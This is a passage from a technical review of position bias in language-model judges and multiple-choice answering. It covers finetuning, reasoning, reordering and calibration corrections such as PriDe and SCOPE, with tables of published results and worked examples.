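| 3,500, with reference answers | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% | 7.2% |

Finetuning on swapped copies made the judge more consistent, but its agreement with GPT-4 rose by less than a point. Nearly three quarters of the remaining inconsistent verdicts still leaned towards the first answer, almost the same proportion as before. Reference answers, which showed the judge what a good reply looked like, reduced the lean towards the first answer more than swapping did. The masking account predicts this, because the references add to the content signal.

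The improvement also depended on testing the judge in the format it was trained on. When the researchers trained it without reference answers but supplied them in the test, its bias toward the first answer rose to 29.4%. Liusie and colleagues suspect that finetuning removes order sensitivity only on tasks similar to those in the training data. They tested FlanT5-11B, whose earlier finetuning included multiple-choice exams. Reordering the options shifted its probabilities by 10 percentage points on reading questions and 42 on summary comparisons. However, the comparisons were also harder for the model, which could explain the difference.

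More recently, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded consistency directly in *J1*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a judge using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own replies and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The training data consisted of 22,000 artificial pairs of answers, made from user requests and maths problems. For the user requests, the worse answer was a reply to an altered version of the request.

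The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs drawn from maths, science, coding and similar benchmarks. "Average accuracy" is the mean accuracy across the two orders. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders is 100% minus the shares for the other two outcomes.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
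| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 25.7% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Both orders of each pair | 58.8% | 39.1% | 24.1% | 36.8% |
| Reward only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% |

Training on both orders of each pair did not change the flip rate. With 22,000 pairs, a random order is already balanced to within about a percentage point, so the swapped copies had little imbalance to correct. The stricter reward lowered the flip rate by another 8.1 points but left average accuracy about the same. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the share it got wrong in both rose by 3.3 points, so much of the gain in consistency came without better judgement.

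The researchers also trained the same model to score one answer at a time, which rules out position bias within a comparison. It gave the better answer a higher score in 53.8% of pairs and tied in 9.4%. With each tie counted as half right, its accuracy was 58.5%, almost exactly the same as that of the judges that saw both answers together, so removing position did not make the model better at the task.

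On JudgeBench, training seems to have reversed the judge's position bias as well as weakening it. Before training, the judge was 25 points more accurate in the original order than in the swapped one. After training with the stricter reward, it was 12 points more accurate in the swapped order, and its flip rate had fallen from 37.4% to 26.0%.

### Do smaller models keep more of the bias?

Testing whether position bias is harder to remove from weaker models by finetuning requires measuring the bias in a small and a large model before and after the same training on a comparison task that is hard for the small one. *JudgeLM* comes close to this test. In one experiment, it trains judges of three sizes on the same data, without adding copies of the examples with the answers in swapped order.

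| Judge | Lean to first / last, 3,500 comparisons | Lean to first / last, 100,000 comparisons | Agreement with GPT-4, 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 19.8% / 6.7% | 12.3% / 5.1% | 83.7% |
| 13B | 14.7% / 6.4% | 11.5% / 5.5% | 85.9% |
| 33B | 9.3% / 5.5% | 6.9% / 5.2% | 90.1% |

The smaller judges kept a stronger preference for the first answer. GPT-4's verdicts don't easily explain this, because GPT-4 slightly favoured the last answer. But the figures don't show that training removed less of the preference from the smallest judge. With more data, the excess preference for the first answer fell by 45% in the 7B judge, 27% in the 13B and 58% in the 33B.

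There are also no usable results from before finetuning. Vicuna 13B, the middle judge before finetuning, failed to give a pair of scores on 77% of the questions. The small judge had learned the task, since agreement was above 80% at every size.

In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) report evidence against the idea that finetuning generally fails to remove position bias in small models. They finetuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on multiple-choice questions, then tested them with every correct answer moved to A, then to B, and so on. Their bias score is the average change in accuracy from the original order, in percentage points.

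| What the model learned to produce | 7B, MMLU | 13B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| The letter and the option's text | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| The same, with more weight on the letter | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| The same, plus training against wrong pairings of letter and text | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The smaller model was twice as biased as the larger one with letters alone, but slightly less biased with any of the other methods. So most of its bias could be removed, but the letters-only method had not removed it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, the smaller model had the lower bias score even with letters alone, 1.3 against 2.8.

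Xue and colleagues think the improvement comes from better matching of letters to option texts. If so, finetuning can appear to fail because the model can't answer the question, when the model only fails to match its answer to the right letter.

In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 21.9% of the PPE Correctness pairs after training on both orders, compared with 36.8% for the 8B model. The paper gives no flip rate for the 70B model before training. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by similar amounts, from 32.3% to 42.0% for the 8B model and from 48.6% to 60.0% for the 70B model.

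The evidence that position bias in weaker models resists finetuning is indirect, because none of these studies reports the position preference of both a small and a large model, before and after finetuning, on the same hard comparison task. A proper test would estimate the offset *b* as well as the flip rate. The results from 2023 and 2024 are also mainly of historical interest, because they come from models far less capable than current ones.

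### Uneven answer positions teach the bias

Finetuning can also create a position bias, just as uneven labels in a model's original training data could. If the better answer comes first in 55% of the training pairs and the model can't tell which is better, the loss is lowest with a logit offset of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, towards the first answer. Under greedy decoding, even this small offset makes the model choose the first answer every time it can't tell them apart.

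Finetuning data can accidentally put the preferred reply in the same position every time, because developers often store preference data as a request, the preferred reply and the rejected reply, in that order. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes a model that takes both replies as input and learns to give the preferred one a high probability. If the preferred reply always came first, the model could achieve a near-perfect loss from position alone, so the researchers randomised the order during training.

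Xue and colleagues suspect that a milder imbalance affected their results. Correct answers were spread roughly evenly over the letters in CommonsenseQA's training set but not in MMLU's, and with letters alone both models were more biased on MMLU. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, though, because after the same training on MMLU, the 7B model did best when the correct answer was A or C, and the 13B model did best when it was B or D.

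Test accuracy can hide this problem if the test answers have the same imbalance as the training data. *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions* (Wang, 2024), a master's thesis at MIT, found that enlarging the training set and balancing it both raised accuracy, and that finetuned models did best when the training and test data had the same distribution. But a model that has learned to favour C also gains accuracy on a test where C is often correct, and only a measure such as the accuracy spread would reveal the bias.

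### Consistency can come from the wrong cue

Training for consistency has a different weakness, because a model can give the same answer in every order without considering which answer is better. For example, a model that gives every option the same probability is perfectly consistent, so Guda and colleagues added a penalty to their objective for spreading probability evenly.

The penalty rules out that solution but not a confident choice based on an irrelevant cue. A model that always picks the longest option is consistent and confident, so it would fully satisfy the objective. One of the paper's results shows that training can increase consistency while reducing accuracy. After training on one set of science questions, Llama 3.2 3B changed its answers on the other test sets 63% less often when the order of the options was reversed, but its accuracy fell by 8.5% relative to its starting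 level.

Rewarding correct answers as well reduces the problem without removing it. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gives a judge +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It also gives +1 if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders and −1 if it doesn't, multiplied by a chosen consistency weight. The table shows the average reward for different strategies under this scheme and under the stricter one used by Whitehouse and colleagues. It uses a consistency weight of 1 and omits small adjustments for length and format.

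| Strategy | Correctness plus consistency | 1 if right in both orders, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first answer | −1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each time | 0 | ¼ |
| Pick the longer answer, when length is unrelated to quality | +1 | ½ |
| Pick the better answer | +2 | 1 |

Picking the better answer earns the most under both rewards. But a judge that can't tell which answer is better does best by relying on some cue other than position, one that stays with an answer when the two swap places. The increase in pairs that Llama 3.1 8B judged wrongly in both orders is consistent with this, although Whitehouse and colleagues didn't test which cues the judge used.

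The finetuned judge may plausibly have learned to prefer longer answers. In their survey of reward design, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) trace length bias to training on a reward that only approximates the quality developers want. Testing the judge on pairs in which the worse answer is longer would show whether it relies on length. If it does, it would pick the worse answer in both orders, and its flip rate would be zero.

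## Does reasoning before answering reduce the bias?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, either because the prompt asks them to (step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting) or because developers have trained them to produce long reasoning by default (thinking models). Reasoning could reduce position bias by strengthening the content signal *d*, since a model that has worked out a sum has a clear reason to prefer one answer. But it could also change the position offset *b*, because the model's choice then depends partly on the reasoning it has written, which may already favour a position.

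Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether reasoning reduces the bias. Li and colleagues conclude that it does, and that thinking models are almost immune to the bias. Xiao Wang, in *More Thinking, More Bias*, found that the longer a model reasons about a question, the more its answer depends on position.

### Smaller spreads on an exam

Li and colleagues repeated their MMLU test with the sentence "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt. A further version also included five examples with the reasoning written out. The table gives the accuracy spread in percentage points.

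| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Without examples, the added sentence lowered the spread for six of the eight models, and the mean fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. GPT-5.2's spread didn't change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's doubled. With about 14,000 questions in each run, chance would produce a spread of less than a point, so DeepSeek-V3.2's increase is probably real. GPT-5.2 did worst with the five reasoned examples. Its spread was 8.1 points, against 2.2 with five examples that gave only the answers.

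The improvement may not carry over to other languages. With step-by-step prompts on translated questions, the spread was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese, 27.5 for Qwen3-30B in Japanese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. With 1,425 questions per position, chance explains only a point or two of each spread. Li and colleagues give no direct-answer results for these languages, so reasoning may still have reduced the bias, but it clearly didn't remove it.

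There is less evidence on thinking models. Li and colleagues tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode. V3.2 became more even across positions, but V4 was already nearly even with step-by-step prompts, and thinking lowered its accuracy. "Nearly immune" is a strong conclusion to draw from two models made by one company.

A related experiment suggests why thinking helps. The researchers placed one useful document among 19 irrelevant ones, at five different places in the list, and found 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking. In two thirds of these, V3.2 without thinking had failed to compare conflicting documents or to pick out the most relevant one. Correcting these failures strengthens the content signal and doesn't require any change in the offset.

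### More bias in longer reasoning

To study differences between questions, Xiao Wang gave each one a position bias score and compared the scores with the length of the model's reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, ARC's challenge set and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The study covered two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters distilled from the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), two ordinary models with step-by-step prompts, and the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

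In twelve of thirteen combinations of model and benchmark, longer reasoning was associated with more bias after controlling for accuracy. The link was often weak, with partial correlations from 0.11 to 0.41, which means that length accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variation in bias that accuracy did not explain. In all the combinations with the four smaller models, the average bias score rose steadily from the quarter of questions with the shortest reasoning to the quarter with the longest.

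The full DeepSeek-R1 had very little bias overall, with a score of 0.019, but it scored 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. If the overall score is an average over questions, that quarter contributes 0.018 of the 0.019, and the other three quarters have almost no bias.

Wang also found that direct answers had a separate bias, which was strong in the Llama model, weak in the Qwen model, and uncorrelated with the length of the reasoning. According to Wang, reasoning replaces this bias with one that grows as the text gets longer. A model with little bias initially could therefore end up with more, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did on MMLU.

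### Does length cause the bias?

Models tend to write longer reasoning on questions that are hard for them, and position also affects more answers on those questions. Long reasoning could therefore be a sign of difficulty and have no effect on the bias. The control for accuracy is meant to rule this out, but it can't do so completely.

The trouble is that accuracy and position bias don't rise and fall together. A model with a firm favourite, right or wrong, shows no position bias, so bias appears only on questions where the model is undecided. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of question:

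| Kind of question | Accuracy over all orders | Bias score | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly right | 100% | 0 | 500 tokens |
| Undecided | 50% | 0.5 | 2,000 tokens |
| Firmly wrong | 0% | 0 | 500 tokens |

Accuracy is uncorrelated with both bias and reasoning length here, so controlling for it leaves the correlation between length and bias at 1, even though both arise only because the model is undecided. A better control would be how close the model's two leading options are before it starts to reason.

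There is direct evidence that indecision lengthens reasoning. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that a thinking model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and reflects at excessive length when its reasoning then contradicts the guess. They supported the causal claim with two interventions, one of which removed the question partway through. If the guess favours a position, it could produce both the long reasoning and the biased answer.

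Correlations between reasoning length and bias can be misleading, as a study of a different bias shows. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models shift numerical estimates towards the side of a threshold that suits their values. For most models other than Qwen's, longer reasoning was associated with less bias, including on eight of nine questions for Claude Opus 4.7. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side that conflicted with their values, so the researchers warn against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. The same caution applies when longer reasoning is associated with more bias.

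Wang's strongest evidence comes from cutting off a model's reasoning at various points, letting the model continue from there, and recording whether the new continuation switches to the option in the model's preferred position. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, the continuation switched to that option in 16% of cases for the earliest cuts and 32% for the latest.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but differences in question difficulty could still explain it. Wang grouped the cuts by their absolute position in the reasoning, so the later groups contain only questions that the model reasoned about at length. Suppose that continuations shift to the preferred position 8% of the time on easy questions and 32% on hard ones, wherever the cut falls. If two thirds of the early cuts come from easy questions and all of the late cuts come from hard ones, the rates are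 16% and 32%, which match the observed rates without any build-up of bias. Comparing early and late cuts within the same pieces of reasoning would remove this problem.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut each piece of reasoning at fixed percentages, using three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models. As the models received more of the reasoning, their accuracy and commitment to an answer rose, mainly because of the reasoning's relevant content. So later reasoning usually moves a model towards the right answer. Any drift towards an answer position has to be a smaller effect within that trend, and this study didn't measure it.

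*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models reach a point after which further reasoning has little or no influence on the answer, even though it often contains hedging. Any extra length after that point therefore can't add much bias. However, the paper tested models on mathematics problems, and a model choosing between listed options may behave differently.

Reasoning can also leave a model's early preference unchanged. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), researchers had models answer after each step of their reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning. Many of those answers were presumably right from the start, but where position had decided the first answer, reasoning that didn't change it would leave the bias in place.

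A researcher could test directly whether longer reasoning causes position bias by limiting its length. They could give a model the same questions with the options in every order, under several length limits, and compare the flip rates question by question. If longer reasoning causes the bias, a tighter limit should reduce flips on the hard questions. If reasoning is longer only because those questions are hard, a tighter limit should leave the flip rate unchanged or raise it.

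### How both studies can be right

Li and colleagues compare the same questions with and without reasoning, while Wang compares questions that received short and long reasoning. The two comparisons can point in different directions. Suppose that position decides the following shares of answers:

| | Easier questions, short reasoning (75% of the test) | Harder questions, long reasoning (25%) | Whole test |
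|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 8% | 20% | 11% |
| Answers after reasoning | 1% | 10% | about 3% |

Li and colleagues found that reasoning reduces position bias on both kinds of question. Wang found that, among reasoned answers, bias is ten times as common when the reasoning is long. Direct answers to the hard questions are biased even more often, so Wang's result doesn't imply that the model should reason less.

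Their results for large thinking models do agree. DeepSeek-R1's bias score of 0.019 is consistent with the near-uniform accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. Wang also found that the remaining bias is in the hardest part of the test. MMLU has few questions that are this hard for a strong model, and Tamba showed that a bias is easy to miss when scores are near perfect. If an exam had only questions like the quarter that drew R1's longest responses, R1's bias score would be nearly four times as high.

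The studies also measure bias differently. Li and colleagues use the accuracy spread, in which opposite preferences on different questions cancel out, so reasoning could lower the spread while the answers still depended on the order. Wang's score is less exposed to this because it is calculated question by question. Li and colleagues' results show that reasoning makes accuracy more even, but flip rates would be needed to show that it makes individual answers stable.

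Wang advises against assuming that reasoning models are robust to order. For a benchmark designer, this is the safer of the two conclusions because it holds whether length causes the bias or is only correlated with it.

### Close comparisons

Mazur's benchmark has judges compare nearly identical stories, the kind of question that gives them the least to reason about. It tests some judges both with and without reasoning on the same pairs.

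| Judge | Flip rate without reasoning | Flip rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 64.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.4% | 66.3% |

With 193 pairs, the margin of error on each difference is nearly 10 points if the two runs are treated as independent, and only Grok's improvement is clearly larger. Both runs used the same pairs, which probably makes the true margin somewhat smaller, so the changes in the other two judges may also be real.

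Reasoning did not fix position bias in GPT-5.4, one of the most capable judges on the benchmark. When the model reasoned before answering and its verdict changed with the order of the stories, it almost always chose the story shown first, so random inconsistency can't explain the changes. At best, reasoning did not weaken this strong preference for the first option.

### Reasoning models as judges

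An earlier study, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), attributed a preference in the other direction to reasoning. It compared reasoning judges with ordinary ones from the same families on four sets of 100 answer pairs with known preferred answers, and concluded that reasoning models consistently favour the last option. The table gives accuracy in per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3, with the preferred answer first, then second.

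| Set of pairs | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton (mixed tasks) | 39 / 93 | 60 / 85 |
| Orca (academic questions) | 59 / 91 | 71 / 82 |
| Python (programming) | 61 / 93 | 76 / 79 |
| Truthy (factual accuracy) | 59 / 79 | 73 / 78 |

Both judges did better when the preferred answer came second, but V3, the ordinary model, had the larger gap on every set, averaging 34.5 points against 11 for R1. Because both models show the pattern, the researchers suspect that it comes from the DeepSeek family's training data. Their figures also suggest that reasoning weakened an existing preference for the last option.

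Applying the log-odds formula to these accuracies gives an average offset of about −1.0 for V3 and −0.3 for R1, with a content signal of about 1.2 for both. This suggests that R1 is less biased mainly because its offset is smaller, rather than because it grasps the content better. But pooling easy and hard pairs shrinks the estimated offset most when a model is firm in its choices, and reasoning may make R1 firmer, so pooling may explain part of the difference. The two models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

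In the other matched pair, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first answer by 25 points on the Emerton set, while the version of it distilled from R1 favoured the second by 11. On the Orca set, both slightly favoured the first. So the preference for the last option isn't consistent even among the reasoning models in the study.

Wang and colleagues propose that reasoning models treat the later option as the conclusion of a train of thought. To test this, they inserted a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek judges shifted further towards the second. V3, which is not a reasoning model, responded similarly, which counts against an explanation specific to reasoning models. The phrase also separates the two answers and draws attention to the second. Testing a neutral sentence in the same place would show whether the appearance of reflection matters.

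On ten-option exam questions, R1's accuracy was almost the same wherever the correct answer appeared. In chemistry, R1 scored 92% with the correct answer first and 91% with it last, while V3 scored 57% and 37%. R1 could answer far more of the questions, so the result is equally consistent with masking and with a smaller offset. V3 favoured the first option here but the last in the preference pairs, another sign that the task helps determine the direction of the bias.

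### Choices without a correct answer

Some choices, such as the choice between two investment portfolios, have no right answer for reasoning to uncover. Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before making this choice, and estimated the offset as before. The percentages in the table show how often each offset would make a model choose the first of two portfolios that it otherwise valued equally.

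| Model | Offset, direct answer | Offset, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 (54%) | 2.63 (93%) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 (59%) | 1.52 (82%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (67%) | 2.13 (89%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 (58%) | −1.14 (24%) |

The first-option preference grew in three models. In Qwen3-8B it became a stronger preference for the second option. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may justify a choice that position had already influenced, or commit the model to whichever path it starts on. They didn't test either idea.

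Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios, so a larger offset alone doesn't mean that position decides more choices. In Llama, a given difference in value moved the scores 4.7 times as much after reasoning, while the offset grew about 15-fold. Relative to content, position had roughly three times as much influence as before in Llama and Gemma, and between 1.6 and 1.9 times as much in the other two models.

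## What do reordering and other corrections achieve?

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option exam and answers A on the rest. It scores 100% if every correct answer is A and 60% if none is. If researchers run the exam four times, with every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D, the average is (100 + 60 + 60 + 60)/4 = 70%. A model with the same knowledge that guesses at random on the other questions would also average 70%. Averaging makes the score fair because the original answer positions no longer affect it, but the model still knows only 60% of the answers.

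Real models show the same effect on a smaller scale. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer on MMLU to A, Llama 30B's score rose from 53.1% to 68.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 67.2% to 65.3%, which put the weaker model ahead. Averaged over all four positions, the scores were 53.4% and 67.2%, almost the same as on the original exam.

### Combining answers from several orders

Researchers can also combine a model's answers to each question. In cyclic reordering, they ask a four-option question four times, moving every option along one place each time so that each option appears once in every position, and take a majority vote. If the model in the example can solve the question, all four votes go to the correct option. Otherwise, each option gets one vote. Breaking those ties at random gives 70% again, but the votes also show which questions the model couldn't solve.

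Averaging the model's probabilities over both orders can recover a weak preference that counting votes misses. In the first section's example, with a position offset of *b* = 0.5 and a content signal of *d* = 0.3, the model picks the first option in both orders, so the votes are tied. But it gives the better answer a probability of 69% when that answer comes first and 45% when it comes last, an average of 57%. If *d* is zero, there is no preference to recover, and the average is 50% whatever the offset.

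*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recommends this method for typed decision models, which are judges that return a probability with each verdict but no explanation. All the models it tested had a position bias. Judges that reply only in text don't supply probabilities, but graded verdicts can partly replace them. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). As with Buchanan and Foster's portfolio scores, half the sum over the two orders gives the position bias and half the difference gives the preference. A judge that gives +2 and then 0 after the swap has a position bias of 1 and a preference of 1. This calculation assumes equal steps on the scale and becomes less accurate near the ends, because a judge can't go above +2 or below −2.

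The main cost is extra calls to the model. The table gives the number needed for 1,000 four-option questions.

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| One order | 1,000 |
| One order and its reverse | 2,000 |
| Cyclic reordering | 4,000 |
| Ten random shuffles | 10,000 |
| All 24 orders | 24,000 |
| PriDe, with 5% of questions reordered | 1,150 |

With two options, one swap covers every order. With four, reversing the order doesn't balance the positions, because the first option moves to last and the second to third. A model that favours both ends of a list still favours the same two options. In tests by Ok and colleagues, combining each order with its reverse removed only about a third of the flips. On some of the questions where the answer stopped flipping, it was consistently wrong.

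### Treating a flip as a tie

A common rule for judges is to present the two answers in both orders, keep the verdict if it doesn't change, and otherwise record a tie. This prevents position from deciding a winner, but it discards any weak preference the judge had.

The effect on accuracy depends on whether ties can be correct. If one answer in every pair is better, a recorded tie counts as an error, so

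accuracy with the tie rule = average accuracy over both orders − flip rate / 2

Judge P in the first section averaged 70% accuracy and flipped on 40% of pairs, so this rule would lower its accuracy to 50%. A recorded tie may be right on MT-Bench, where human raters can also call ties. Soumik (2026), in a second paper titled *Judging the Judges*, found that the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with MT-Bench's human raters by 4.7 points.

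Scoring a pair as a tie when the verdict flips with the order of the answers pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a model wins 80% of the consistent verdicts, but half of all pairs flip. If each tie counts as half a win, the model's win rate is 65%. A reader who sees only the 65% can't tell whether the two models are close or the judge is unreliable.

### PriDe: estimate the preference, then divide it out

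Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe to avoid reordering every question. It has four steps:

1. Take a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all four cyclic orders.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over the four orders. Every option has carried every label once, so the content adds the same amount to each label's average. The differences that remain are the model's preference among the labels on that question. Rescale these preferences to add up to 1.
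3. Average the preferences over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each label's probability by the average preference for that label, and choose the label with the highest result.

*SATA-BENCH* (2025) gives an example in which the preferences for A to D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. On a new question, the model gives the labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Division gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B. (The paper misprints the third result as 1.0.)

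PriDe doesn't need correct answers, but it needs the model's answer probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers, which adds many calls. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* notes that in pairwise judging, the reordering in step 1 is a swap.

Dividing a probability by a constant is the same as subtracting a constant from the model's score. PriDe is therefore the right correction if the offset is the same on every question, as in the masking account. If the offset changes with difficulty, a single estimate can be wrong for every question. The table shows what happens with two options when half of the sample is easy and half is hard. A positive offset favours the first option. The figures are rounded.

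| Offset on easy questions | Offset on hard questions | PriDe's estimate | Left on easy questions | Left on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the second row, PriDe removes only half of the bias on hard questions and creates the opposite bias on easy ones. The new bias may do little harm, because models usually answer easy questions based on content. In the third row, the two preferences cancel in the average, so PriDe changes nothing. This could happen with Gemini 2 and Phi-4, whose preferences reversed when researchers removed the reading passages.

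Zheng and colleagues found that a bias estimate from one subject usually worked on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. They advise making a new estimate when the type of question changes. It makes sense to do the same when difficulty changes, for example by making separate estimates for questions the model answers with high and low confidence.

Ok and colleagues compared dividing out a model's position preference with combining results from an order and its reverse. Each method roughly halved the variation in accuracy between positions, and using both made accuracy more even than either did alone. Dividing out the preference hardly changes the flip rate, and it left more cases where moving the options swapped two models' ranks than combining the orders did.

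### Moving the correct answers to unpopular positions

Jeong and colleagues' method, SCOPE, changes where the correct answers appear instead of adjusting the model's probabilities. It uses prompts without meaningful content to find which positions a model prefers, then puts correct answers more often at the positions the model rarely picks. If the model picks A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each, SCOPE puts 14.3% of the correct answers at A and 28.6% at each of the others. If the model chose by position alone, it would then be right 22.9% of the time.

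The researchers prove that this rate cannot exceed chance, which is 25% with four options. But spreading the correct answers evenly already gives 25%, whatever the model's preference. SCOPE therefore penalises a biased model instead of only removing its advantage. The model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise answers A would score little more than 60%, while an equally knowledgeable model that guesses at random would score 70%. In a more extreme test, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the researchers put correct answers only at positions it seldom chose.

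### Identical dashes and full-text answers

Nowak and colleagues, who used nonsense questions to show that models copy answer patterns from worked examples, also propose using their question format to correct for bias in ordinary benchmarks. The format marks every option with the same dash instead of a letter, and the model answers with the full text of an option. A small language model then matches each reply to the option closest in meaning. Each question needs only one call, and in a test with Gemma 3 12B the procedure took about 3% longer than asking for letters.

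Across 13 models and five benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between answer positions fell to a third of its previous level on average. Because variance is a squared measure, this means the typical difference in accuracy fell by about 42%. The variance fell to 11% of its previous level on CommonsenseQA but only to 99% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options. Qwen3-30B showed no improvement on average.

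On every benchmark except GPQA, the researchers moved the correct answers in the worked examples together with those in the test questions. Some of the reduction therefore came from stopping the models from copying the examples. A further run on CommonsenseQA left the examples unchanged, and the published ratios for that run average about 0.33 instead of 0.11. So the method still reduced the variance when copying couldn't explain the reduction, but by much less.

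In the same run, individual answers barely became more stable across orders, with a measure of their agreement rising from 0.760 to 0.776 (1 is perfect agreement). Accuracy can become more even across positions while the answers to individual questions still change with the order.

The format can also lower accuracy. In MMLU-Pro's original order, Nemotron 3 Nano's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 53.3% and Qwen3-30B's from 74.6% to 70.9%. Nowak and colleagues say they don't try to correct position bias, since the options still appear in a list. Their method removes cues from the labels, and evaluators can combine it with reordering.

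### Letting a judge answer "Equal"

A judge that must choose between two similar answers may choose by position, so allowing it to call a tie should reduce this bias. Zarei and colleagues tested this with their four judges, using 1,200 swap tests for each of the two layouts, article first and article last. When the judges had to choose, flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%.

With the "Equal" option, a judge can also answer "Equal" in both orders, which is consistent, or in only one, which is not. Total disagreement is the share of pairs with either a flip or a single "Equal". Adding the option made flips less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, but total disagreement rose in six. Instead of reversing their verdict, many judges now named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other.

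An "Equal" option can affect even judges that almost never choose it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" in only one of 1,200 swap tests, but its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

The researchers then had the judges write an analysis of each summary before comparing the two on four separate criteria. The table shows the outcomes for two judges as percentages of swap tests. The last column leaves out every pair with an "Equal" verdict.

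| Judge and prompt | Same winner | Flip | "Equal" once | "Equal" twice | Flips among remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, article first, forced choice | 72.9 | 27.1 | – | – | 27.1 |
| With "Equal" | 48.2 | 12.8 | 26.4 | 12.6 | 20.9 |
| With "Equal" and analysis | 14.9 | 3.4 | 14.9 | 66.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last, forced choice | 54.1 | 45.9 | – | – | 45.9 |
| With "Equal" | 57.1 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 42.4 |
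| With "Equal" and analysis | 8.9 | 9.3 | 27.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |

GPT-4o-mini shows how ties can hide inconsistency. Its flip rate fell from 45.9% to 9.3% because it called so many ties. When it named a winner in both orders, it still picked the same position about half the time. A judge that always answered "Equal" would have a flip rate of zero but would be useless for choosing between summaries.

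Zarei and colleagues report that the analysis and the "Equal" option together cut total disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the four criteria separately without either change. That baseline often produced more flips than asking for one overall verdict. Compared with the original forced choice, total disagreement fell in seven of the eight combinations but rose from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. The judges named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

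Some of the ties were probably justified. With the overall question, pairs that judges called equal in both orders had an average semantic similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs where they picked a winner in both orders. But nobody asked people whether the summaries were equally good. The number of ties also depends on a judge's settings. On the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time with low reasoning effort and 2.3% with high effort, although each figure comes from a single run.

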